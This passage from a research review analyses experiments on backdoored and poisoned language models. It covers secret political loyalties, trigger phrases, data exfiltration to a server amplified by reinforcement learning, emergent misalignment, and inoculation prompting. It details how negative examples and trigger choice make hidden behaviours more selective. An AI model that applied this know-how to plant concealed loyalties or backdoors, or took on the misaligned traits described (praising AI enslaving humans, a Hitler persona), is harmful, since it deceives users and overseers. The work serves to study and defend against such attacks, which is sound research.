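In the post, they inferred that larger models are more selective, and wrote that "more capable models produce higher-quality secret loyalties". The paper does not repeat this.

The original evidence for a size effect was fairly weak. In the wrong situation, the seven-billion-parameter model was slightly less selective than the smallest one, so the trend comes entirely from the largest model. The post gives no sample sizes or intervals for these figures. The 12-point gap between 73% and 85% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance with 100 conversations per model, but not with 50. The experiment also tested only one model of each size, so even a real difference between them might not be due to size.

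The post tested models on held-out conversations of the same kind as the training data, whereas the paper used conversations from Grok-4 that deliberately differed from it. This would explain the lower activation rates, because a learned behaviour usually weakens in unfamiliar conversations. The positive-only model's activations in the wrong situation may have fallen from 74% to 22% for the same reason. Near-misses from the same generators as the positive examples would share their phrasing as well as their subject, and nothing in training without negative examples would stop the model reacting to both.

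In the paper, the positive-only model had a selectivity of 61% on the harder half, so a different mixture of the same two halves could not bring its score down to 26%. Either the near-misses in the post were much harder, or the model was different.

The models trained with negatives are more puzzling, because they misfired more often on the familiar kind of near-miss. They misfired on 15% to 27% of the near-misses in the post, although they had seen thousands of that kind in training, and on about 2% of the unfamiliar ones in the paper. A general weakening of the loyalty does not fully explain this. If the seven-billion-parameter model's logit had fallen by the same amount everywhere, the fall in activation from 93% to 69.5% would correspond to a fall in false activations from 27% to about 6%, but the paper reports 1.5%.

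Perhaps Grok-4 wrote near-misses that were easier to recognise, or the judge's instructions changed. Lamerton and Roger may also have retrained the models, since their account of computing costs mentions "earlier model-organism iterations". They do not explain why the two sets of figures differ, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

These differences help explain why the effect of negative examples persisted but the effect of model size did not. In the post, negatives reduced activations in the wrong situation by 47 percentage points, while increasing model size from seven to 32 billion parameters reduced them by 12. Once the models trained with negatives had all reached about 98%, size could make little further difference. The positive-only model still made many errors, so the effect of negatives remained visible.

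This could hide a real size effect. In the post, the largest model's odds of a false activation were about half the middle model's. If the same had been true in the paper, where the middle model had three false activations in 200 conversations, the largest would have had one or two. It had five, which doesn't support the earlier trend, but the numbers are too small to refute it.

The small model's high selectivity may also depend on the test set. A later group tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the group's own data and measured a selectivity of about 74% for the wrong principal and 79% for the wrong situation. Models of different sizes could have differed noticeably on a test that hard.

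### Whether the negatives made the difference

The effect of negative examples is large in both versions. But it is estimated by comparing one positive-only model with one other model of the same size, and the two may differ in more than their negative examples.

Lamerton and Roger report no repeated training runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. The confidence intervals account for variation in the choice of test conversations but not between training runs. The three models trained with negative examples misfired at such similar rates that a 20-point difference seems unlikely to be due to chance. But positive-only training may vary more from run to run, since its data doesn't show when the behaviour should not occur. Another positive-only run might have given a selectivity of 65% or 90%.

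The amount of training is also unclear. If the positive-only model was trained on just the positive part of the original set, it had about 39,000 conversations instead of 60,237 and, with the same number of passes, about a third fewer training steps. If Lamerton and Roger replaced the negatives with more positive examples, it had about 54% more positives than the model with negatives. Their remark that the loyalty needs the full file of about 60,000 samples to reach an activation rate of "70–77%" slightly supports the second possibility, since only the positive-only model reached 77%. Extra positives could have raised that model's false-activation rate, though probably not by enough to explain a fifteenfold difference.

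We also can't tell which kind of negative example caused the improvement, because the two kinds always appear together. The wrong-principal examples may have fixed only the confusion between politicians, or they may have taught the model to be more careful with extremists in general, which would also help in the wrong situation. The toy model suggests that either kind alone could fix one type of error and make the other worse.

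A further complication is that the negative examples show the model refusing, while the positive ones show it going along with an extremist. The roughly 21,000 negatives may therefore have worked partly as ordinary safety training, which makes a model less willing to do harm for anyone. In their forum post, Lamerton and Roger similarly suggested that negative training weakens the loyalty in unfamiliar conversations.

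A general habit of refusing cannot be the whole explanation, because the model still encouraged extreme supporters of its principal in 69.5% of conversations, so it must have learned to distinguish them from other extremists. But negative examples may be less effective when the hidden behaviour is harmless. A plain answer to a question about Hogwarts is much more similar to a Voldemort quotation than a refusal is to encouragement of violence, and it doesn't draw on the original model's safety training.

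Some of the false activations may have come from the original model, since the smallest one already gave loyal-looking replies before the loyalty training. The seven-billion-parameter model might also have encouraged some of the extremists in the paper's test conversations before that training, but Lamerton and Roger do not report how often it did. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 39% figure for extreme opponents was caused by the loyalty training and how much was there already. Negative examples would remove both kinds of error, but only the errors caused by the training are relevant to how the hidden behaviour spreads.

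The KL penalty discouraged changes on ordinary chat, so even the positive-only model received some information about where the loyalty did not belong. The experiment therefore measures only what near-miss negatives add to such a penalty. Without the penalty, positive-only training might also misfire on ordinary chat, and adding negatives might make a larger or smaller difference. The results do agree with the toy model about the limits of such a penalty. In the toy model, keeping behaviour on ordinary prompts unchanged did not remove most of the false activations on near-misses.

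Outsiders cannot easily settle these points, since Lamerton and Roger chose not to publish the training data or the finished models for safety reasons.

### Three models with diluted training data

Lamerton and Roger trained three more seven-billion-parameter models to test whether the loyalty would survive when most of the training set was ordinary conversations. They added WildChat conversations until the poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. Each model saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times, counting repeats, so the runs differ mainly in the amount of ordinary conversation.

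| Poisoned share of training data | Activation rate | Selectivity, wrong situation | Selectivity, wrong principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% [54.6 to 68.0] | 100% [98.1 to 100] | 100% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% [57.7 to 70.8] | 98.5% [95.7 to 99.5] | 100% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% [48.6 to 62.2] | 100% [98.1 to 100] | 100% |

The three models together misfired three times in 600 wrong-situation conversations and never in 300 conversations with the wrong principal. They activated less often than the undiluted model (60.5% on average, compared with 69.5%), a gap larger than chance would usually produce. There is no steady trend across the three levels of dilution.

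The diluted models had moved about five times as far from the original on ordinary chat as the undiluted one, although they were at least as selective on near-misses. The movement may have nothing to do with the loyalty, because WildChat contains replies by ChatGPT, and a Qwen model trained on many of them will probably start to write more like ChatGPT.

Lamerton and Roger do not make clear whether the training data for these runs still included the near-miss negatives, and what the runs show about negative examples depends on this. They call the original training set about 65% poisoned, which counts only the positive examples as poison. In the forum post, they likewise describe the diluted sets as positive examples in benign data. Neither description rules out that the benign data included the near-misses.

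If they were, the diluted models are three more cases in which training with negatives gave high selectivity at the same size. That would make it less likely that the original result was a lucky run, but it would not show how much results vary under positive-only training.

If they were not, the runs seriously challenge the idea that near-misses are necessary. Large amounts of ordinary chat would have taught the model when not to show the behaviour about as well as 21,000 purpose-made near-misses, though with a somewhat lower activation rate. This would be surprising, because the KL penalty on the same kind of chat did not do so for the positive-only model. But hundreds of thousands of real conversations probably include some angry political ones and some dangerous requests that ChatGPT refused, so a large enough collection could contain near-misses by accident.

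## Experiments with planted triggers and false activations

Researchers can create near-misses of a fixed trigger on demand by leaving out or moving a word. Experiments with triggers have therefore compared sets of negative examples that Lamerton and Roger did not try.

Most of these experiments mixed the positive examples with ordinary ones that lacked the trigger, which are easy negatives like the bread recipe. A run without near-misses such as essays about Hogwarts therefore shows what a model learns from positive examples and easy negatives, not from positive examples alone.

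### A trigger sentence and its fragments

A model trained to respond to a long trigger can also respond frequently to parts of it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found this with BERT, a language model much smaller than today's, in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They fine-tuned BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In some training reviews, they inserted a sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend and changed the review's label to one chosen in advance. They tested the classifier with the full sentence and with shorter sentences made from parts of it.

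The table shows how often each classifier gave the chosen label to reviews that should have received the other label. The last column is for a revised method, described below.

| Sentence added to the review | Clean classifier | Trained on the full sentence | Revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 6.21% | 95.97% | 95.66% |
| I watched it with my friends | 6.90% | 94.41% | 10.60% |
| I watched it last weekend | 6.70% | 92.65% | 6.31% |
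| I watched it at a nearby cinema | 5.77% | 39.59% | 7.44% |
| My friends watched it at a nearby cinema | – | 12.31% | 8.10% |
| My friends watched it last weekend | – | 80.31% | 9.29% |

The clean classifier's rate of 6% to 7% comes from ordinary mistakes, so no method could be expected to do much better. The classifier trained on the full sentence has a far higher rate for most of the fragments, which are sentences that people actually write in film reviews.

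The fragments also differ a lot from one another, and they differ even more in Yang and colleagues' experiment with Amazon reviews. The trigger there was a sentence about buying something from a store with friends last weekend. The two fragments that mentioned last weekend set off the behaviour more than 99% of the time, while the other three did so 7% to 45% of the time. The classifier seems to have learned mainly the end of the sentence, which isn't apparent from the 55% average across the five fragments.

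The revised method used a trigger of three words that all had to appear (for IMDB, "friends", "cinema" and "weekend"). The researchers also added negative examples, which were reviews that contained only two of the words and kept their original label. They trained only the three words' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent them at the network's input.

On IMDB, the average false-activation rate over the five fragments fell from 63.85% to 8.35%, while the activation rate hardly fell. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the average false-activation rate fell from 99.23% to 10.27%, and the activation rate fell only from 99.49% to 98.50%.

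The negative examples do not fully explain this. If training changes only the embeddings of the three trigger words, a review that contains none of them gets the same label as before, with or without negative examples. The new trigger also made the test easier, since three of the five IMDB fragments contain just one of the three words. Yang and colleagues report no runs that leave out one change at a time, so their results do not show how much each change contributed.

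They do explain that the negatives came from reviews of both classes, which is important. If they had inserted "friends" and "cinema" only into favourable reviews, the pair would always have occurred with a favourable label, and the classifier could have learned it as a second trigger. Similarly, if every near-miss in a chat model's training data ends in a refusal, the model might learn to refuse near-misses even when the request is harmless. To avoid this, the ordinary replies in the negatives need to be as varied as the original model's replies to such prompts.

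### The missing comparison

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained models with and without near-misses while keeping the trigger and the training method the same. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to name the emotion in a short message. Each prompt contained an instruction and a message, and the trigger was two common words, one for each part. If both words were in their places, the model was supposed to answer "joy" whatever the message said.

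The next table gives the results with about 1,600 positive examples. Every run also included the original 16,000 messages. An asterisk marks the kinds of near-miss that were in the training data. Each of these kinds had as many examples as there were positives.

| Position of the trigger words | No near-misses | Two kinds | Five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in their places (activation rate) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
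| Instruction word alone, in its place | 1.9% | 2.4%* | 1.4%* |
| Message word alone, in its place | 100.0% | 2.6%* | 1.7%* |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2% | 44.3% | 1.4%* |
| Both in the message | 100.0% | 22.6% | 1.7%* |
| Both present, but swapped | 94.0% | 3.0% | 1.2%* |
| Message word alone, in the instruction | 93.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Instruction word alone, in the message | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

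A clean model answered "joy" to 2% to 3% of the near-misses, so only figures well above that are a sign of false activation.

Without near-misses in its training data, the model learned a much simpler rule than the intended one. It answered "joy" almost every time the message word appeared anywhere in the prompt, regardless of the instruction word. This rule fit all the positive examples and all the ordinary messages, so nothing in the training data contradicted it.

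The toy model from the theory section spread its weight evenly over the required features, but the real model put nearly all of it on one. As a result, testing only the instruction word would have given a selectivity of 98%, while testing only the message word would have given about zero.

Adding two kinds of near-miss as negative training examples, each with a single word in its proper place, removed that error. It also reduced false activations on kinds of near-miss that were not in the training data, such as swapped words, where the rate fell from 94% to 3%. But when both words were in the same part of the prompt, the model still activated falsely in 44% or 23% of cases, depending on the part. These rates fell to the level of the clean model only after Huang and colleagues added those cases as negatives too.

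This agrees with the prediction that negatives help most with the near-misses they cover. Based on the toy model, incomplete negatives might also have led to worse results on the uncovered kinds than using no negatives, but there is no sign of that here. All the uncovered kinds either improved or stayed at the level of ordinary mistakes.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the negatives were added to the other data. The run with five kinds of negatives had about 8,000 more training examples than the run with none, and so probably more training steps. Huang and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, which does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. However, they also trained with about 160, 480 and 800 positive examples, and without near-misses, the message word alone set off the behaviour in 86% to 100% of cases at each amount. Extra training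 steps are unlikely to explain a difference that large and that specific to one word.

Models that read images as well as text take the same kind of shortcut. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) includes triggers that combine a visual pattern with a piece of text, planted in two models with seven billion parameters. When the planted behaviour was a refusal, the text alone triggered it in at least 99.8% of cases, and the visual pattern alone never did. The models used the pattern somewhat more when the behaviour concerned the image's contents, such as naming one object as another. In one such case, the text alone triggered the behaviour 23% of the time, and the two together did so 36% of the time.

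### How many negatives, and what they cost

Near-misses can weaken the intended behaviour if there are few positive examples. With about 160 positives, LLaMA-7B's activation rate was 99.9% without near-misses, 39.6% with two kinds and 28.1% with five. With about 480 positives, it was 100% in all three runs, so near-misses no longer weakened the behaviour once the model had enough positives and near-misses.

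Having too few near-misses also causes false activations. In one run, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 480 positives. When each kind of negative was as common as the positives, the instruction word alone set off the behaviour 3.4% of the time. Halving the number of negatives raised this to 35.1%. Using more negatives than positives brought little further improvement.

Given these results, comparing two false-activation rates on their own is risky. In the run with 160 positives and five kinds of negative, the false-activation rate for the message word alone was 16.7%, compared with 99.7% without near-misses. But the activation rate also fell by almost three quarters, so part of the apparent gain in selectivity came from the behaviour becoming weaker everywhere.

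### Three sizes of LLaMA

Huang and colleagues also trained LLaMA models with 13 and 30 billion parameters on the same task, using all five kinds of near-miss each time. The table compares the results at the smallest amount of poisoned data with those at an amount where the results had stabilised.

| Positives | Model | Activation rate | False activation, instruction word alone | False activation, message word alone |
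|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 160 | 7B | 28.1% | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| | 13B | 70.0% | 17.0% | 4.8% |
| | 30B | 50.8% | 0.6% | 39.4% |
| About 1,600 | 7B | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| | 13B | 98.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| | 30B | 100.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

With few examples, the size that looks most selective depends on which word the tester leaves out. The 13-billion-parameter model relied more on the instruction word, while the other two relied more on the message word. With ten times as many examples, all three sizes misfire about as rarely as a clean model, so the test can't show a size effect. The same is true of Lamerton and Roger's loyalty models.

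Huang and colleagues conclude from the full set of runs that larger models need more poisoned examples before the behaviour becomes reliable, but the evidence is rather erratic. The largest model's activation rate was 96.5% with about 480 positive examples, fell to 50.3% with about 800 and rose to 100% with 1,600. This swing within one model is bigger than most of the differences between model sizes. Souly and colleagues found no such increase with size in their pretraining experiments.

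The runs without near-misses used only the seven-billion-parameter model, so these experiments have the same gap as the ones with the political loyalty.

### When training stops

The number of training steps can also change the result. To compare the loyalty they had trained with a simpler behaviour, Lamerton and Roger trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to declare its love for the same politician whenever the user said a particular odd sentence about a sunset. They measured the activation and misfire rates on 200 prompts at several points during training.

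The model's activation rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training samples and reached 100% by 896. The misfire rate peaked slightly later, at 21% near 1,024 samples, and then fell to 1% by 16,000. Someone who stopped training as soon as the behaviour worked reliably would therefore have reported a selectivity of roughly 80%, rather than the 99% reached by 16,000 samples.

In theory, positive examples alone should not produce the fall, so something else must have discouraged the misfires. Ordinary examples without the sentence would do that, and so might the KL penalty that Lamerton and Roger used in their other runs. Either one has little to correct until the misfires begin, which could explain why the model learned to show the behaviour before it learned to withhold it. Haselhorst and colleagues saw the same order with their Voldemort model.

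An experimenter could easily mistake a difference in learning speed for a difference in selectivity. If one model takes longer than another to pass its peak, it will look less selective after the same number of samples, even if both would end up at 1%. The peak also makes it unsafe to stop two runs when each first reaches the same activation rate, because one may be about to improve and the other may not.

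### Phrases that fail to contain a behaviour

Some phrases work much worse as triggers than others. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to forward a user's question to an outside server and use the server's answer. They trained a separate model for each of nine trigger phrases. A comparison model, trained with no trigger in its poisoned examples, contacted the server on 32% of ordinary prompts.

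The best phrases looked like formatted instructions, such as the start of a list of answer choices or a line telling the model that it is a database expert. Models trained on these phrases contacted the server on 94% to 95% of prompts containing the phrase and on 0% to 18% of prompts without it. Short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" did far worse. Models trained on them learned the behaviour but barely tied it to the phrase, contacting the server on 28% to 29% of prompts without it, almost as often as the model that had no condition.

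Ordinary prompts are the easiest test of selectivity, so 18% is a poor result. The range of 0% to 18% means that some trigger phrases confine the behaviour very well and at least one does not.

Lai and colleagues suspect that the length of the phrase matters more than its rarity, because the medical phrases were rare in general text and still leaked. They leave the cause open, and they cannot determine it from their nine phrases because the long ones were also instructions with a predictable place in the prompt, while the short ones came from the middle of clinical descriptions. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), false activations on ordinary prompts fell from about 1% for one-word triggers to 0.1% for five-word ones, which offers some support for the length explanation.

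A model may also respond to words that were never in its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also gave harmful replies to alternative trigger words, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. The second finding is consistent with the behaviour of the LLaMA model that reacted to the message word wherever it appeared.

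The nine-phrase results all come from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Lai and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to models that almost never showed the behaviour. Because the server returned correct answers, contacting it earned more reward. Qwen3-8B's use of the server rose from about 1% to about 30% of test prompts with the trigger, and stayed at zero on prompts without it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reached about 73% with the trigger and stayed at around 7% without it.

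So a behaviour can become much stronger without becoming less selective, though this may not last. Contacting the server is rewarded on every prompt, and a model avoids learning to do it without the trigger only as long as it never tries. In a run without any trigger, Qwen3-8B never contacted the server in the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but did so on nearly every training prompt by step 300. The run with the trigger had shown no misfires by step 220, which is too early to rule out a similar jump.

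### From words to meanings

When a condition is defined by meaning, a model may learn only part of it. LLaMA-7B ignored one of two required words, and the model Lamerton and Roger trained only on positive examples appears to have ignored the requirement that the user support the politician. It is hard to predict which part a model will ignore, since even three sizes of the same model relied on different words. Testers therefore need a separate set of near-misses for each part of the condition.

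The benefit of near-miss negatives probably carries over as well. It appears both with single words and with a three-part political condition.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Before fine-tuning, nothing leads a model to treat two common words differently, and "joy" is a normal reply to many messages. The loyal replies were much less like the original model's replies. This may be why the positive-only loyalty model's highest misfire rate was 39%, while the LLaMA model misfired more than 90% of the time on most kinds of near-miss.

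Full coverage is also much harder to achieve. According to Huang and colleagues, a trigger with *n* words, each with a fixed place, has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete versions. That is only two for their own trigger and six for a condition with three parts. But while a word is simply present or missing, part of a condition about the user can fail in many ways. "The user supports somebody else" covers every other politician, and a user's views can be extreme to any degree. A developer can include examples of each kind but never all of them, so selectivity depends on how well the model generalises from the near-misses it has seen. The partial results with LLaMA-7B, where false activations fell to 3% for some uncovered kinds and stayed at 44% for others, suggest that this could vary widely.

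Training only the trigger's embeddings has no obvious equivalent either, because no short list of words carries the meaning of "extreme" or "obsessed".

Trigger experiments are least informative about the effect of model size. Even a small model can tell whether a prompt contains the word "cinema", so a test with fixed words barely measures any advantage larger models have in distinguishing similar people and intentions. Even if larger models are no more selective with triggers, they could still be either more or less selective than smaller ones when the condition depends on meaning.

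## Experiments in which a trained trait spreads beyond its context

Researchers who want to contain an unwanted trait have run most of the experiments on conditions defined by meaning. They train a model on examples of the trait, add something meant to confine it, and count how often the trait appears elsewhere. An attacker who wants a selective hidden behaviour faces the same technical problem, though with the opposite motive, so these experiments also test negative examples.

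### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people), up from 0% before the training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

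This was positive-only training, since every example answered a coding request. Both the activation breadth and the action breadth grew, as GPT-4o went from writing flawed code to praising Nazis. In the trigger experiments, the behaviour misfired without changing form. The backdoored film-review classifier, for example, still gave its one chosen label, but to the wrong reviews.

In two experiments, misalignment spread more to prompts that resembled the training prompts, as the theory predicts. When Betley and colleagues trained models to continue number sequences with numbers that have sinister associations, such as 666, the models were most misaligned on questions in the same format as the training prompts. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python strings.

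*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. When the lengths were similar, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Experiments that compare positive and negative examples therefore need replies of similar length, or they may measure the effect of length instead.

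### Why a narrow solution is harder to learn

A model could fit the insecure code perfectly by writing flawed code and leaving its other answers unchanged. Soligo and colleagues, as summarised in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), argue that this doesn't happen because becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming misaligned in one domain, and the general solution is more stable. In the toy model, too, a sharp boundary needed a much larger change.

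Harmful traits may spread especially easily because the original model already has a general feature that training can strengthen. Betley and colleagues cite research that found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then activates on unrelated questions. In the toy model, this would be an extra feature shared by positive examples and near-misses. A habit of quoting Voldemort probably doesn't draw on an equally broad feature, so results on harmful advice may overstate how far a harmless behaviour would spread.

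Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Another method might find a narrow solution, and penalties seem to help. But according to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the KL penalty made the misalignment general again.

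### Good examples and KL regularisation

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to confine misalignment to the training domain in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model separately on insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice, then tested it on general questions and on new questions from the training domain. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers across the four datasets.

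| Training | General questions | Training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| With 5% random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| With 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The good examples, only about 270 conversations from other domains, removed nearly nine tenths of the spread without weakening the trait in its own domain. For the selected set, the researchers chose replies to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and they left out refusals. This selection roughly halved the remaining misalignment, so the choice of examples mattered as well as their number. However, each figure comes from a single training run per dataset.

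The KL penalty reduced the spread about as much but also nearly halved the trait in its intended context. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the harmful training examples themselves, so it opposed what those examples taught. The same penalty kept a model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators. The model got 0% to 1% of the harder problems right, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty. Lamerton and Roger computed their penalty on ordinary chat, so it should interfere less with the intended behaviour.

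*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding harmless, unrelated chat to training data containing harmful financial, medical and sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly in some cases and never eliminated it.

### Cues that bring the trait back

General questions are an easy test of whether a trained trait stays in its context, and a model can pass it while still misbehaving on questions closer to that context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient and 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, and when a user asked how to make quick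 money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

The harmless recipes were good negative examples for one part of the condition because they showed the model that a recipe without fish should be normal. But no example showed a conversation about fish that wasn't a recipe, and the harm then spread to such conversations. The toy model made the same kind of error after training on only one kind of near-miss.

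Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without a coding cue. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer inside a Python-like template.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% |
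| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, GPT-4o showed the trait at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mixture. Raising the share of ordinary conversations from 10% to 80% hardly changed GPT-4o's behaviour with the cue. Large numbers of easy negatives limited the trait on ordinary questions but did little to limit it on prompts that looked like the training data.

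Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which misalignment emerged only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the training data. Such a threshold evidently depends on the test questions, because Dubiński and colleagues still elicited misalignment with only 5% insecure code when the questions included the coding cue.

Training on good conversations after the insecure code had a larger effect. With 10,000 of these conversations, the rate with the cue fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the cue. Some of that fall may reflect a weaker trait overall rather than better discrimination.

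Training can also broaden a model's behaviour but confine it to a narrow condition. Dubiński and colleagues reused a dataset from 2025 research on "weird generalisation". The dataset has 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions ask for an unusual answer format. In that format, the trained GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions. Without the format, it behaved normally. The model had inferred a whole persona from biographical facts but tied it to the format, which is an easy feature to detect.

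### Inoculation prompting

Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment on their standard questions if the users in the training data had openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Inoculation prompting, a method based on this effect, uses a system prompt that requests the unwanted trait during training, and the developer removes the prompt afterwards. If the method works, the model produces the trait when someone requests it and otherwise behaves normally.

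To reduce the spread of a trait, the request in the training prompt has to describe that trait, and an arbitrary trigger is not enough. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) compares four prompts for training on insecure code. A prompt asking for malice in general and one mentioning insecure code both reduced emergent misalignment. An irrelevant phrase did not, and neither did a prompt worded much like the one about code. A plausible explanation is that a request already makes the trait more probable, so the training replies change the model less. In the formula from the theory section, *G* would be smaller.

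Some results from Dubiński and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either false answers it had written itself when asked to or answers from another model. When the prompt again included that request, the version trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the general questions, compared with 21.6% for the other version. With a similar or opposite prompt, the version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. Using a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. This benefit could still matter for hidden behaviours, since other models wrote the training replies for Lamerton and Roger's loyal models.

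After inoculation, a trained trait often still appears well outside its intended context. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation lowered misalignment on general questions only from 18.8% to 11.5% in their seven-billion-parameter model. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when there was no system prompt. When the instruction was restored, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time, far more often than without inoculation.

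Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt also brought the persona back. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying brought it back in up to 90% of replies in some runs and in none in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring it back. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under very similar wording, so how similar a prompt must be depends heavily on the inoculation prompt and the training run.

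The failures under opposite instructions suggest that models partly learn the wording of a request instead of its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with a newly invented token instead of an ordinary phrase. Negating the prompt often still elicited the trait, though how strongly varied between runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's hidden states under different prompts. Prompts that brought the trait back more strongly produced hidden states closer to those under the inoculation prompt, as one would expect from the similarity term *K*.

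### Varying the contrast prompts

Ordinary inoculation trains a model only on positive examples, with a request for the trait as the activation condition, so the training data don't show when the trait should be absent. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added negative examples and called the method stratified inoculation prompting.

The training data mixed a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one setting, the wanted trait was replying in French and the unwanted one was writing entirely in capitals. A small share of the examples were clean, with normally capitalised French. The mixed examples kept the inoculation prompt ("You write every response in ALL CAPS"), while the clean ones received contrast prompts from four families.

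An earlier account of the work by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, which covered five of the six settings, gives an example of each family. The neutral prompt is an instruction to be a supportive assistant, and the unrelated statement is about where snow leopards live. The two near-misses are a semantic negation, which is an instruction to use only lowercase letters, and a direct negation, which quotes the inoculation prompt with an instruction not to follow it.

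The researchers measured leakage with six kinds of test prompt that did not request the unwanted trait. Some shared the inoculation prompt's domain, keywords or sentence structure, such as "You give thorough financial advice" where the inoculation prompt had asked for reckless advice. The table shows the average strength of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, over three training runs per setting.

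| Unwanted trait and model | Clean examples under the request | One neutral prompt | Four families | Four families, repeated | All examples clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 50.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capitals, Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.7 | 50.8 | 41.8 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
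| Harmful financial advice, OLMo 2 32B | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice, Llama 3.1 70B | 75.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 29.7 | 19.7 |
| Average | 53.2 | 43.1 | 34.8 | 22.4 | 15.8 |

These are trait scores, not false-activation rates, and zero isn't always a realistic target. The original Mistral model scored 27.8 for flattery with a standard assistant prompt, so the score of 25.3 after stratified inoculation probably reflects little or no spread from the training.

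In the first three columns of figures, each model was trained on the same clean examples for one pass. Only the attached prompts differed, so the number of clean examples cannot explain the fall from 53 to 35. About half of the fall came from moving the clean examples from the request to a neutral prompt, and the rest came from using four families of prompts. In the capitals setting, one neutral prompt barely lowered the score, but using varied prompts cut it by two thirds.

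The exceptions were that the neutral prompt increased leakage of the poetic style and that variety made no clear difference to the medical advice. Each setting also had its own trait and data, so the table can't show whether larger models leak less.

For the fourth column, the researchers took 250 distinct clean examples, enough to fill 5% of the 5,000 training positions, and repeated them until they filled 25%, attaching different contrast prompts to different repeats. Leakage was then about as low as when distinct clean examples, each used once, filled 25% or 50% of the positions. Repeating the 250 examples further, to fill half of all positions, slightly increased leakage on average. A developer may therefore need fewer distinct replies than contexts to show them in.

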